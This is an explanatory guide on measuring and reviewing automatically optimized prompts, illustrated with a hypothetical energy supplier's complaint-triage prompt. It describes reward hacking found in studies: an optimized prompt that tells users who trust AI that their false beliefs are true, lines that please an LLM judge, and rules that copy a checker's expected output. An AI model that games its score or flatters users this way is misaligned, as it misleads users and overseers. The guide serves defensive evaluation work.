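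For that kind of fault, the company needs a second score that does not share the judge's weakness. An independent judge that ignored the phrase would give both prompts 73%, and the disappearance of the 12-point gain would be a clear warning. But judges often have similar preferences. If the second judge passed 30% of bad replies containing the phrase, it would give the phrase prompt 79% and appear to confirm half of the gain. Wahi therefore recommends checking whether an exploit that works on one judge also works on the others. The energy supplier can add the phrase to copies of 100 bad replies and see whether either judge passes more of the copies than the originals.

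Using the same judge to grade replies to new complaints would reveal a prompt that overfits the selection set, but not this fault. The search also must not use the second score, because an optimizer that used both scores could find replies that exploit both judges.

If the test finds that a judge favours the phrase, banning it is a weak fix. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, many of the added rules banned the wording of a loophole but not the mechanism behind it, and later plans used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the new rule. Banning "your safety is our priority" would still allow "we always put your safety first". The company should change the rubric so that the judge gives credit for specific safety instructions but not for general assurances, and repeat the test with several different phrases.

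Deliberate interference is a separate risk. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that tampered feedback can make optimized prompts less safe. They suggest comparing several independent measures and investigating large discrepancies, but they did not test this defence. It would work only if the measures came from separate sources, since anyone who controlled all of them could make them agree. The energy supplier therefore keeps its second judge under a different account from the first, and only the compliance officer can change the second judge's rubric.

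## Measuring whether the selected prompt is really better

Even if the energy supplier corrects its labels and repairs every fault in its scoring function, the winning prompt's score on the selection set will probably be too high, because the optimizer chose the winner by that score.

### Why the highest score is misleading

Every score on a sample depends partly on luck. A prompt that marks 85% of all complaints correctly might get 88% of one sample right and 82% of another. If the company chose one prompt in advance and tested it on many samples, these errors would average out. But the highest of 50 scores tends to be too high, because a prompt is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value most.

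Fifty equally good prompts will still get different scores on 200 complaints, and the optimizer will return the one with the highest score. That prompt's lead disappears on new complaints. This happens even if every complaint is scored correctly, because 200 complaints are too few to separate similar prompts.

Yang and colleagues found an early example of this problem in 2023, a gap between OPRO's training and test accuracies. Some developers of newer optimizers acknowledge the problem. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) write that the winning prompt's validation score is biased upward because it is the highest of the candidates' scores, and they keep a separate test set for their results.

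### The size of the overstatement

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive how large the error should be. If an optimizer scores K candidates of equal true quality on the same n new examples and picks the highest, the expected overstatement is

overstatement = κ<sub>K</sub> × √(v / n)

Here κ<sub>K</sub> is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The variance per example of the noise that the candidates do not share is v. When every answer is either right or wrong, v is half the share of examples on which exactly one of two equally good candidates is right, so a v of 0.05 means this happens on 10% of the examples.

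Noise that the candidates share, such as from an unusually easy set of complaints, cancels out when the optimizer compares them. If the seed prompt scores high or low by chance, the measured gains of all the candidates shift equally. On a new set of examples, this chance error is as likely to raise the gains as to lower them.

The table shows the overstatement in percentage points for v = 0.05.

| Examples | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 50 candidates |
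|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| 64 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Halving the overstatement takes four times as many examples. Adding candidates increases the overstatement more slowly than adding examples reduces it. If the energy supplier scored all 50 candidates on all 200 selection complaints, the formula would give an overstatement of 3.6 points, about half of the seven-point gain the supplier measured.

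Usually some candidates really are better than others, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality. The real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

h = s² / (s² + v/n)

and the overstatement becomes (1 − h) × κ<sub>K</sub> × √(s² + v/n). Suppose there are four candidates, s is 5 points and v is again 0.05. With 16 examples, the winner appears to be 7.7 points better than the average candidate, but only 3.4 of these points are real. With 256 examples, it appears to be 5.3 points better and 5.0 are real. The larger set gives a more accurate score and also leads to a better choice.

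Many optimizers compare each rewrite with the current prompt and keep it only if it scores higher. This rule adds to the bias when most rewrites make the prompt worse. Suppose a rewrite is truly five points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of five points. The optimizer will keep the rewrite about 16% of the time, and when it does, the rewrite will appear 2.6 points better on average. The search can therefore record one gain after another while the prompt gets worse.

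### Twenty rounds on the same examples

The formula assumes new examples for each choice, but most optimizers reuse one selection set for the whole search. Hu and Tang studied the effect of this reuse with a simple loop. In each of 20 rounds, a language model read the current instruction and four errors, then wrote four rewrites. The program kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types). The selection sets had 16, 64 or 256 examples, and Hu and Tang held out another 600 for measurement.

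The main study recorded its hypotheses and tests before the first run, and repeated each setting eight times with small Qwen models from 2024. The four errors came from a separate pool of examples, so a larger selection set did not also give the model more to learn from. The study discloses that its analysis program was finished ten minutes after the runs started, when 16 of 336 were complete.

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. On the bank messages, the loops with 16 examples raised the selection score by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

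Larger selection sets led to better prompts on TREC, where going from 16 to 256 examples raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

In separate exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out examples. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites raised the score, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered it in every setting. Stronger rewriting models hardly changed this.

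The predictions were about right on average. For rewrites that the loops accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 examples (predicted 9.0) and 3.2 points with 64 examples (predicted 3.8). These predictions allow for real differences between candidates, which Hu and Tang had estimated from a pilot. Predictions for single tasks could be several points off. On the bank messages with 16 examples, the overstatement was 12.9 points instead of the predicted 7.0. A company can use the formula to spot a doubtful gain, but it can't reliably estimate the real gain by subtracting the predicted error.

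In Hu and Tang's tests, requiring stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite helped with single decisions but did not improve complete runs. When the rules were tested on one decision at a time with 16 new examples, accepting any measured improvement lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the stricter rules avoided this loss. In complete runs, a rule that used pilot data to set its threshold ended 2.1 points below accepting any measured improvement, and a rule that chose on half of the examples and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC because it also rejected most of the good rewrites.

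This may be because reusing the same examples already makes the loop accept fewer rewrites. When a prompt scores well by luck, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score on those examples, which blocks some harmful changes and probably some useful ones. Drawing new examples each round removes this obstacle. In a small exploratory test on TREC, it doubled the accepted rewrites but lowered the final held-out gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points.

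The main study used old models and very short starting instructions, which are easy to improve. Hu and Tang therefore ran the loop again with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction it had already optimized. With 16 examples, the measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on the bank messages, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 examples, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after they knew the first results, so this part is exploratory.

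### Selection scores in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two optimizers that people use in practice. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table shows the gain in points, averaged over five runs, on the selection examples and on the 600 held-out examples.

| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Measured gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Measured gain, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
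|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A user of GEPA with 16 selection examples and a good starting prompt would have seen a gain of 25 points on either task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. This does not cast doubt on the GEPA paper's own results, which come from separate test sets.

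GEPA's held-out gains were no larger with 256 examples than with 16, probably because the smaller set allowed a much wider search for the same number of model calls. Starting from the one-sentence prompt, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 examples and nine with 256. MIPROv2, by contrast, proposed almost the same instructions with both set sizes, and the larger set nearly doubled its held-out gain on TREC. A small selection set can therefore be good enough for finding a prompt but not for measuring how good it is.

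GEPA's overstatement was also larger than the formula predicts. Starting from the one-sentence prompt on TREC with 16 examples, it was 26.5 points, but the formula predicted 14.1. GEPA had used the same examples to decide which prompts to keep as parents, so luck had already inflated the candidates' scores before the final choice.

The starting prompt's score can be just as misleading on a small set. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, its accuracy on 16 examples ranged from 30 points below its held-out accuracy to 7 points above it. The overstatement therefore compares gains over the starting prompt, because comparing only the winner's small-set and held-out scores would miss this error.

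### Gains compared with a no-effect baseline

A company that has no held-out results yet can at least estimate how large a gain the search would have produced by luck alone. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* for GEPA and for SkillOpt, a program that edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if the selection score rises. Their tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

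They calculated the difference between the chosen prompt's score and the seed prompt's score on each selection example, then shifted these differences to average zero. To simulate a candidate no better than the seed, they drew from the shifted differences at random and randomly flipped their signs. They simulated as many candidates as the optimizer had tested, kept the highest gain, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points.

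| Run | Examples | Candidates | Measured gain | Median with no effect | 95th percentile with no effect | Gain on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

On MATH-500, SkillOpt and GEPA each had a measured gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt had tried 20 edits on 50 problems, so luck alone would have produced a gain of about that size, and almost none of the gain remained on the test problems. GEPA had tried three prompts on 100 problems. Its gain was above the 95th percentile of gains expected from luck alone, and most of it remained on the test problems.

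Four runs cannot validate a threshold, and the simulation treats the candidates as independent although each one builds on earlier ones. Giummarra and colleagues also report a Qwen3.8-27B result that is another reason not to rely on the threshold. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, a larger gain than any 95th percentile in the table, but accuracy on the test questions fell by 3.2 points. They had not saved a no-effect simulation for that run. The plain seed prompt scored 82.2 on the test questions, far above the 62.0 at the start of the search, so the selection runs probably differed from the test in more than the choice of questions, a kind of problem that a no-effect baseline can't detect.

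GEPA's gains on MATH-500 are among the better evidence that prompt optimization can produce lasting improvements. The share of correct answers on 250 test problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen, and both results remained significant after correction for eight comparisons. With the optimized prompt, Qwen solved 22 problems that it had missed with the seed prompt and missed three that it had solved. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving answers in the form the scoring code required, such as exact values instead of decimals. This is useful if the final system needs that form, but it isn't an improvement in mathematical ability. Each result also comes from a single GEPA run, so another run might do better or worse.

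### A research agent tested on new topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports another held-out test, this one of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA rewrote the agent's two system prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the target model. The score, from 0 to 1, was zero if the answer was wrong and otherwise depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims.

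The experiment used 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for selection and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared in more than one of these sets. Separating the topics matters because GEPA reads the feedback tasks when it rewrites a prompt and can copy facts from them. If the test contained other questions about the same articles, the copied facts could raise the test score without making the agent better at research.

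On the 500 test tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The gain on the 24 selection tasks had been 0.202, more than two and a half times as large. Although the average rose on the test tasks, 147 of them got worse, while 287 improved and 66 stayed the same.

Lumer and colleagues ran the whole optimization three times and found a test gain each time (0.079, 0.130 and 0.112), so the gain was not the result of one lucky search. The corresponding selection gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147. The selection gain was smallest in the third run, where it also overstated the test gain the least, by 0.034, compared with 0.123 and 0.160 in the other two.

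The selection gain was probably inflated because GEPA chose the best of seven candidates on 24 tasks with a noisy LLM judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the feedback tasks, but this is a less likely cause because the selection tasks covered different topics. Lumer and colleagues also measured the gain on the 24 feedback tasks, where copied answers should help most, and found it was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics.

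### How many examples to select on

More selection examples make each comparison more precise but leave less money for trying new prompts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BudgetAPO, an optimizer designed around this tradeoff. It scores the seed prompt on 16 examples, estimates the standard deviation σ of the scores, and then picks the number of examples n, between 10 and 30, that should bring the standard error σ/√n down to about 10 points. On a set of graduate-level questions with σ = 0.48, ten examples would give a standard error of 15 points, so BudgetAPO uses about 23.

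With a limit of 250 model calls and two rewrites per round, ten examples allow 11 rounds of search and 25 examples allow four. In 105 runs on seven tasks, BudgetAPO's average held-out gain was 4.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the best of five other optimizers. But 13% of its rewritten prompts were more than a point worse than the seed prompt on held-out examples, as were 27% of MIPROv2's. An owner who releases whatever the optimizer returns will therefore sometimes replace a prompt with a worse one.

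### The final measurement

A fair measurement needs examples that played no part in the search. The procedure has five steps.

1. Group related examples by customer, incident or topic, and put each whole group on one side of the split.
2. Freeze the split before the search, and keep the held-out examples where neither the optimizer nor the people revising prompts can see them.
3. When the search is over, score the seed prompt and the winner on the same held-out examples.
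4. Report the average difference between the two prompts, with its uncertainty.
5. Retire the held-out set once its results have influenced further decisions about the prompt.

For the energy supplier, one power cut may lead to 20 complaints from the same street, and one customer may write four times about the same boiler. If some of these complaints are in the selection set and others are held out, the held-out test partly repeats the selection test, even if every complaint has its own record number. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions whose exact text appeared both in their held-out set and among the remaining examples. Removing these questions did not change the conclusions, but searching for duplicates is still worthwhile because it takes only minutes.

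The company should run both prompts at the same time, with the same version of the target model and the same settings. Scores can still vary. In Hu and Tang's GSM8K runs, the same starting instruction scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on the same 600 problems, even though the model always picked its most probable next word.

Suppose the seed prompt marks 328 of the 400 held-out complaints correctly (82%) and the winner marks 344 (86%). The gain is four points, and since the gain on the selection set was seven, the overstatement is three. Only complaints on which exactly one prompt is right affect the difference. The winner alone is right on 34 complaints and the seed prompt alone on 18. With q as the share of such complaints, 52/400 or 0.13, and d as the gain, the standard error is

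SE = √((q − d²) / n) = √((0.13 − 0.0016) / 400) = 0.018

The 95% confidence interval for the 4.0-point gain runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. If the company treated the two scores as coming from separate samples instead of paired ones, the interval would run from −1.1 to 9.1, which includes zero. If many complaints come from the same customers, the company should calculate the interval by resampling customers instead of single complaints, because related complaints provide less information than independent ones.

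The owner also needs the difference in penalties, because the optimizer used penalties to select the prompt. Suppose the seed prompt has 20 misses and 52 false alarms, for a penalty of 452, and the winner has 10 misses and 46 false alarms, for a penalty of 246. The winner catches 14 urgent complaints that the seed prompt missed, but misses 4 that the seed prompt caught. The reduction of 206 has a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 370. The interval is wide because each miss adds 20 points to the penalty, which makes nearly all of the result depend on those 18 complaints.

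A smaller held-out set is better than none. Across 151 of Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection examples, the gains measured on the selection set were typically off by 15.5 points (root mean square). Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused examples removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so 64 examples often can't show whether a prompt improved. If exactly one of the two prompts is right on 13% of complaints, as above, the company would need about 400 complaints for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points, and about 1,100 for a true gain of three points.

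Testing several prompts on the held-out set and keeping the best can also turn it into a second selection set. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared seven alternative prompt configurations for a panel of LLM judges on 120 held-out items. The best was 5.83 points more accurate than the original, but the gain was no longer significant after correction for seven comparisons. A replication found a gain of 5.00 points, which makes a real improvement more plausible. If the seven tests had been independent and none of the prompts had been better, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would have been 30%. The energy supplier should therefore choose one winner before it uses the held-out set, or correct for the number of finalists it tests.

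The same problem arises when a test set is reused. The first comparison on the 400 complaints is fair because nobody used them to make or choose either prompt. If the owner then keeps revising the winner and testing it on the same complaints until the result looks good, she is selecting on them. With ten equally good versions and v = 0.05, the best result would be about 1.7 points too high. The error would be larger if staff read the prompt's mistakes on these complaints and wrote rules to fix them. Giummarra and colleagues mention the reusable holdout, a statistical method meant to keep repeated tests valid, but a company that receives 300 complaints a day can label a new set instead. The old 400 can then join the selection set for the next search.

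## Reading the winning prompt before it is used

The held-out test shows how much of the winner's gain carries over to new complaints, but not what produced the gain. An exploit that works on the selection complaints will usually work on the held-out ones too, because the company grades both with the same scoring function. Since the prompt is ordinary text, someone can read it to look for the exploit.

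*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a shortcut that can be found by reading the prompts. Its experiments gave language models a designated channel for requesting information before they made a decision. After GEPA optimized the prompts, those for two Qwen models contained rules for predicting the answer from visible features of the task, so the models could decide correctly without using the channel. Success on episodes held out from optimization would not have revealed this, but the printed prompts did.

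### Whether the prompt describes the exploit

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built three environments with deliberately flawed scores to test whether an optimizer that finds an exploit writes it into the prompt in plain words.

| Environment | Task | Fault in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Rewards following the hint when there is one, and a correct answer otherwise |
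| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Rewards agreeing with users whose past conversations show uncritical trust in AI advice |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases (rock, roll, dice) and criticize the result | An LLM judge reads the self-criticism, so pointing out a weak link can lower the grade |

The researchers used GEPA to optimize prompts for these scores and reinforcement learning to train models on the same scores. They checked whether each GEPA prompt described the exploit, and whether each trained model mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. They compared prompts and models that exploited the score at similar rates.

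In all three environments, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation also described it, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. Biddulph and Carroll's post on the study gives no rates for this result, so it doesn't show how large the difference is. The comparison also favours prompts, because the researchers chose environments in which a model can exploit the score without reasoning about it. They expect a model's reasoning to reveal exploits more often in programming tasks, where an exploit usually takes planning.

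The clearest prompt came from the sycophancy environment, where the score rewards telling certain people what they want to hear. The prompt told the model to look through its record of past conversations and classify each user as a skeptic or a believer. Skeptics were users who consulted doctors, lawyers or union representatives, or who checked facts. The model had to tell them that their suspicion was a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake. Believers were users who followed advice without review or refused outside help, and the model had to confirm their suspicion as "objectively true".

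The prompt also included a sample reply for each group. The skeptic is told that there is no scientific evidence that the tiles are tracking them, and that a professional could help. The believer is told that industrial surveillance is "a documented reality" and to use signal-blocking pouches. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the score would see that the model gives people different facts depending on how trusting they are. The opening sentence, which told the model to "maximize reward", is another warning sign, because instructions for helping a user don't need to mention a reward.

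The strategy of the models trained by reinforcement learning was much less clear. In their reasoning, they only sometimes wrote that they did not share a user's belief, and very rarely wrote that they were treating users differently based on trust.

### Prompt sanitization

Prompt sanitization means removing the instructions that exploit the score and keeping the rest. In the experiments, a language model did the editing. Afterwards, the score (Ĵ in Wahi's notation) generally fell, true performance (J) rose and exploitation became less frequent. Biddulph and Carroll could measure true performance because they had designed the environments and knew what a good answer was.

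A lower score is not a reason to restore a deleted line, because removing an exploit should lower a score that rewards it. A company that rescores its sanitized prompt with only the original judge will be inclined to restore the lines it most needs to remove.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic way to shorten a prompt by deleting whatever does not contribute to the score. On the sycophancy prompt, it removed most of the style rules and the sample replies but kept the sorting of users, which made the exploit easier to see. Sanitizing the short version left advice to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology or stress, and recommend steps such as therapy. This advice now applies to every user. The example is only an illustration, because the experiments did not combine shortening with sanitization.

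Shortening a prompt by score is useful for understanding it but risky for producing the version to deploy. If the selection set contains no complaint about a carbon monoxide alarm, a rule about such alarms doesn't affect the score, so the program would delete it.

### When the text and its effect differ

In a few of the tests, the sanitizing model removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but did not stop. One leftover phrase in the sycophancy prompt was an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID". When using these words, the model tended to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience, even though the instruction looks stylistic. In the exam environment, some hints were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answers. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading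 script" made it copy the script's answer more often. Sample replies in a prompt can also encourage an exploit, because the model may imitate it even if no instruction describes it.

An exploit that the model already uses before the search may not appear in the prompt. In an early version of Word Chain, the task told the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so the optimizer gained nothing by telling it to leave the criticism out. The researchers had to change the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Similarly, if the energy supplier's model already pads its replies under the seed prompt, the winning prompt doesn't need a line about length. A reviewer who finds no such line can't conclude that the judge's preference for length has had no effect.

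Older research found much larger gaps between a prompt's apparent meaning and its effect. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi et al., 2021) studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors, or lists of numbers, that training adjusts directly. Replacing each vector with the nearest word turns such a prompt into text. The paper found continuous prompts that performed a task within about 2% of the best ones but translated into an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed et al., 2023) replaced readable prompts with strings that look like gibberish but lead to similar outputs, and found that these strings could also work on other models.

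Those searches adjust numbers or individual tokens, and nothing in them favours readable text. In GEPA, by contrast, a language model writes the candidates. Biddulph and Carroll never saw it produce a completely unreadable prompt, and would expect one only if someone trained the rewriting model to produce it. With this kind of optimizer, the more likely problem is readable text whose meaning does not explain its effect. The sentences about honey and dolphins from Agrawal and colleagues are an extreme case.

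Expert-sounding approval of a prompt's text is also weak evidence that the prompt will work. Wahi's system reversed six changes that its LLM reviewer had approved, because they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi notes that the reviewer grades the text rather than its outcomes. Human reviewers know more about the company and its customers, but they can't predict the target model's behaviour from the text either. They can use the text to decide which instructions are unacceptable and which need a test.

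### A line-by-line review

The energy supplier's two complaint handlers and its compliance officer each read the winning prompt separately, then compare notes. They follow seven steps.

1. Put the seed prompt and the winner side by side, and mark every line that is new, changed, moved or missing.
2. Beside each new line, write what it is for and which complaints it should affect.
3. Look for details copied from the selection complaints, such as names, streets, dates and distinctive phrases.
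4. Look for words and habits that please the judge without helping the customer.
5. Find out why any rule disappeared or became weaker, and check the labels of the complaints that led to the change.
6. Look for rules that treat customers differently because of who they are, where they live or how they write.
7. Remove the doubtful lines, separately and together, and score the prompt again.

Comparing the winning prompt with the old one matters most for missing rules, because someone who reads only the winner can't see what the optimizer deleted. The tax rules that vanished from Wahi's compliance prompt would have stood out beside the old version. Moved lines also matter, because a model may prioritize an instruction based on its position. In one of Wahi's tests, a prompt called for tools that were not available. A polite instruction at the end not to use them had no effect, because the original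 command came earlier. The model kept calling the tools until the new instruction was at the top of the section and explicitly took priority.

The reviewers also have to read the lines that did not change, since comparing the final prompt with the seed prompt won't reveal a fault they share. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that the search inside optimizers like GEPA is opaque. When they started from a defective seed prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. A finished prompt doesn't show why the optimizer made each change, so the company should save a log that links every edit to the errors that led to it.

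A program can do part of step 3. Wahi's reviewing model rejects a change if it finds a stretch of about ten or more words copied from a training case, or an identifier that occurs in exactly one case. A separate scan rejects text that tells the model to read files or run commands, which appeared three times. These checks are easy to run, but each finds only what someone thought to look for. A paraphrased case passes the ten-word check, and a street name passes the identifier check if it appears in complaints from two neighbours.

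Sample replies need stricter rules than instructions because they can copy a case. Wahi requires each sample reply to replace names and dates with placeholders, reconstruct the general pattern instead of quoting, and set out a situation, the principle that applies, a wrong response and a right one. If nobody can state the principle, the example probably teaches only the case it came from.

Step 4 is harder, because Singhal and colleagues warn that a hacked prompt tends to look reasonable, and the long, repetitive prompts in their tests give a reviewer more to read. It helps to have the rubric and the record of the judge's mistakes at hand. An instruction to "acknowledge the customer's feelings" sounds harmless, but if the judge gives a point for those words, the reviewers should ask whether customers would miss the sentence if it were gone.

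In step 6, some differences are intended. The owner asked to prioritize customers in fragile health, so a rule that does this is correct. A rule that gives less attention to complaints with spelling mistakes has no such justification, even if it matches the labels.

The reviewers should make their first notes without knowing how much each line adds to the score, since people find reasons to justify a line they think is worth five points. If they send objections back to the optimizer for another attempt, they should read the result just as carefully. Wahi's optimizer remembers the reviewer's objections and gets up to three attempts, and Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third may simply be better tailored to the reviewer.

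### Wahi's test for memorized rules

A rule with a specific number or name may be memorized, or it may be the company's policy, so rejecting every specific rule would make the prompt worse. Wahi's optimizer added thresholds and prohibitions that any contract specialist would recognize as the governing standard, and a ban on numbers would have removed them.

Wahi instead asks whether a rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced, and whether a fact about the field makes it correct or only something in the test set. Suppose the complaints optimizer adds the line "Mark a complaint urgent if the heating has been off for more than 24 hours." The rule passes if the company's service standard sets a 24-hour limit, but the same wording fails if the optimizer chose 24 because three misclassified complaints mentioned a day and a half without heating.

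The reviewers therefore need to find out where the rule came from, which isn't clear from its wording. They can search the service standard for the 24-hour limit, and the log for the complaints that led to the edit. If they find no source, they can ask the owner whether she wants the limit. If she does, she can adopt it as policy, which gives the company a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the test cases. She may also notice that 24 hours is too long for a family with a newborn to wait.

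Most of the rules in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) fail the test. The paper used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. GEPA could change only the agent's system prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 in one phase and 195 in the next. The added text included a checklist that could help with any task, but also lessons for individual tasks, listed by name with exact file paths, error messages and fixes. One lesson gave the folder and the web-server response that the checking program expected.

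Another lesson listed text that the statistics program RStan prints while it runs, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", because the checking program looks for it. The test separates running RStan properly and keeping its output, which is good practice on any such task, from printing the words without running the analysis, which would satisfy only this checker.

Wahi's question helps a reviewer find rules that depend on the test cases, but it can miss a line that exploits the judge. For example, an instruction to write long replies would raise the score even on new complaints if the same judge graded them. The second half of the question, about why the rule is correct, should catch this, but a reviewer who thinks only about replacing the cases could miss it, so it is worth asking separately whether the line would still help if the company replaced the judge.

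### Reviewing the complaints prompt

Suppose the winning prompt for the energy supplier has five lines. The optimizer kept the seed prompt's two sentences and added the other three lines.

1. Read the complaint and mark it urgent or not urgent.
2. Draft a reply to the customer.
3. Mark as urgent any complaint that involves danger, a loss of heating or power, or a customer in fragile health, even if the writer sounds calm.
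4. Treat complaints from Alder Street as urgent.
5. Make every reply between 140 and 150 words long.

The optimizer deleted nothing. Line 3 matches the owner's original request and would be correct for any set of complaints. The remark about calm writers probably came from complaints the model got wrong, but a gas leak is just as dangerous when a polite customer reports it.

Line 4 has no obvious purpose, so the handlers search the selection set and find six complaints from Alder Street, all sent during one power cut and labelled urgent. Four mention the loss of power, which line 3 covers. The other two ask only about spoiled food. Staff marked those two urgent because they knew the street still had no power, which the model could not have learned from the text. Line 4 therefore fails Wahi's test. It also gives priority to everyone on one street, whatever they write about. The ten-word check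 would have missed the line because it copies only two words, and the identifier check would have missed it because the street name appears in six complaints.

Line 5 keeps within the owner's 150-word limit but adds a minimum that nobody asked for. The handlers know that the judge tends to score longer replies higher. They can't think of a customer who would be better off with 140 words than with 60, so they mark the line as probable judge-pleasing.

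The company then tests each version on the 200 selection complaints and on 300 newly labelled ones, of which 60 are urgent. The judge used in the search and an independent judge also grade the new replies from 1 to 5. In an earlier test, the independent judge did not grade padded copies of replies higher than the originals.

| Version | Penalty, 200 selection complaints | Penalty, 300 new complaints | Grade from the search judge | Grade from the independent judge |
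|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five lines | 98 | 176 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Without line 3 | 186 | 321 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Without line 4 | 138 | 173 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Without line 5 | 98 | 176 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Without lines 4 and 5 | 138 | 173 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Line 3 is clearly useful. Without it, the model misses 14 of the 60 urgent new complaints instead of 7, and the penalty rises by 145 points.

Line 4 also looks valuable on the selection set, because deleting it adds two misses and 40 points. The misses are the two complaints about spoiled food, which account for one percentage point of the winner's accuracy on that set, or a third of the three-point overstatement the company found earlier. On the new complaints, the line's only effect is three false alarms about bills from Alder Street. Three false alarms would be weak evidence by themselves, but the handlers already had a good reason to delete the line,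 and they now know that deleting it does no measurable harm on new complaints.

Deleting line 5 lowers the search judge's grade by 0.3 and raises the independent judge's by 0.1. That gain is too small to show that shorter replies are better, but the difference between the judges suggests that the search judge was rewarding length itself. If the company had rescored the prompt only with the search judge on the selection set, it would have kept both bad lines.

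Removing lines one at a time can give misleading results when two lines have the same effect. If another line also told the model to treat loss of heating as urgent, deleting either one alone would change little, and the company might wrongly drop both. The company therefore also scores the final combination. Three added lines give only eight combinations, but twelve would give 4,096, so reviewers of a longer prompt should group lines by purpose and test the groups.

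Rescoring takes far more computing than reading. In one of Wahi's runs, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose errors, draft changes and review them, and about 45 million to run the tests. Here, rescoring the five versions takes 2,500 runs of the target model, not counting grading.

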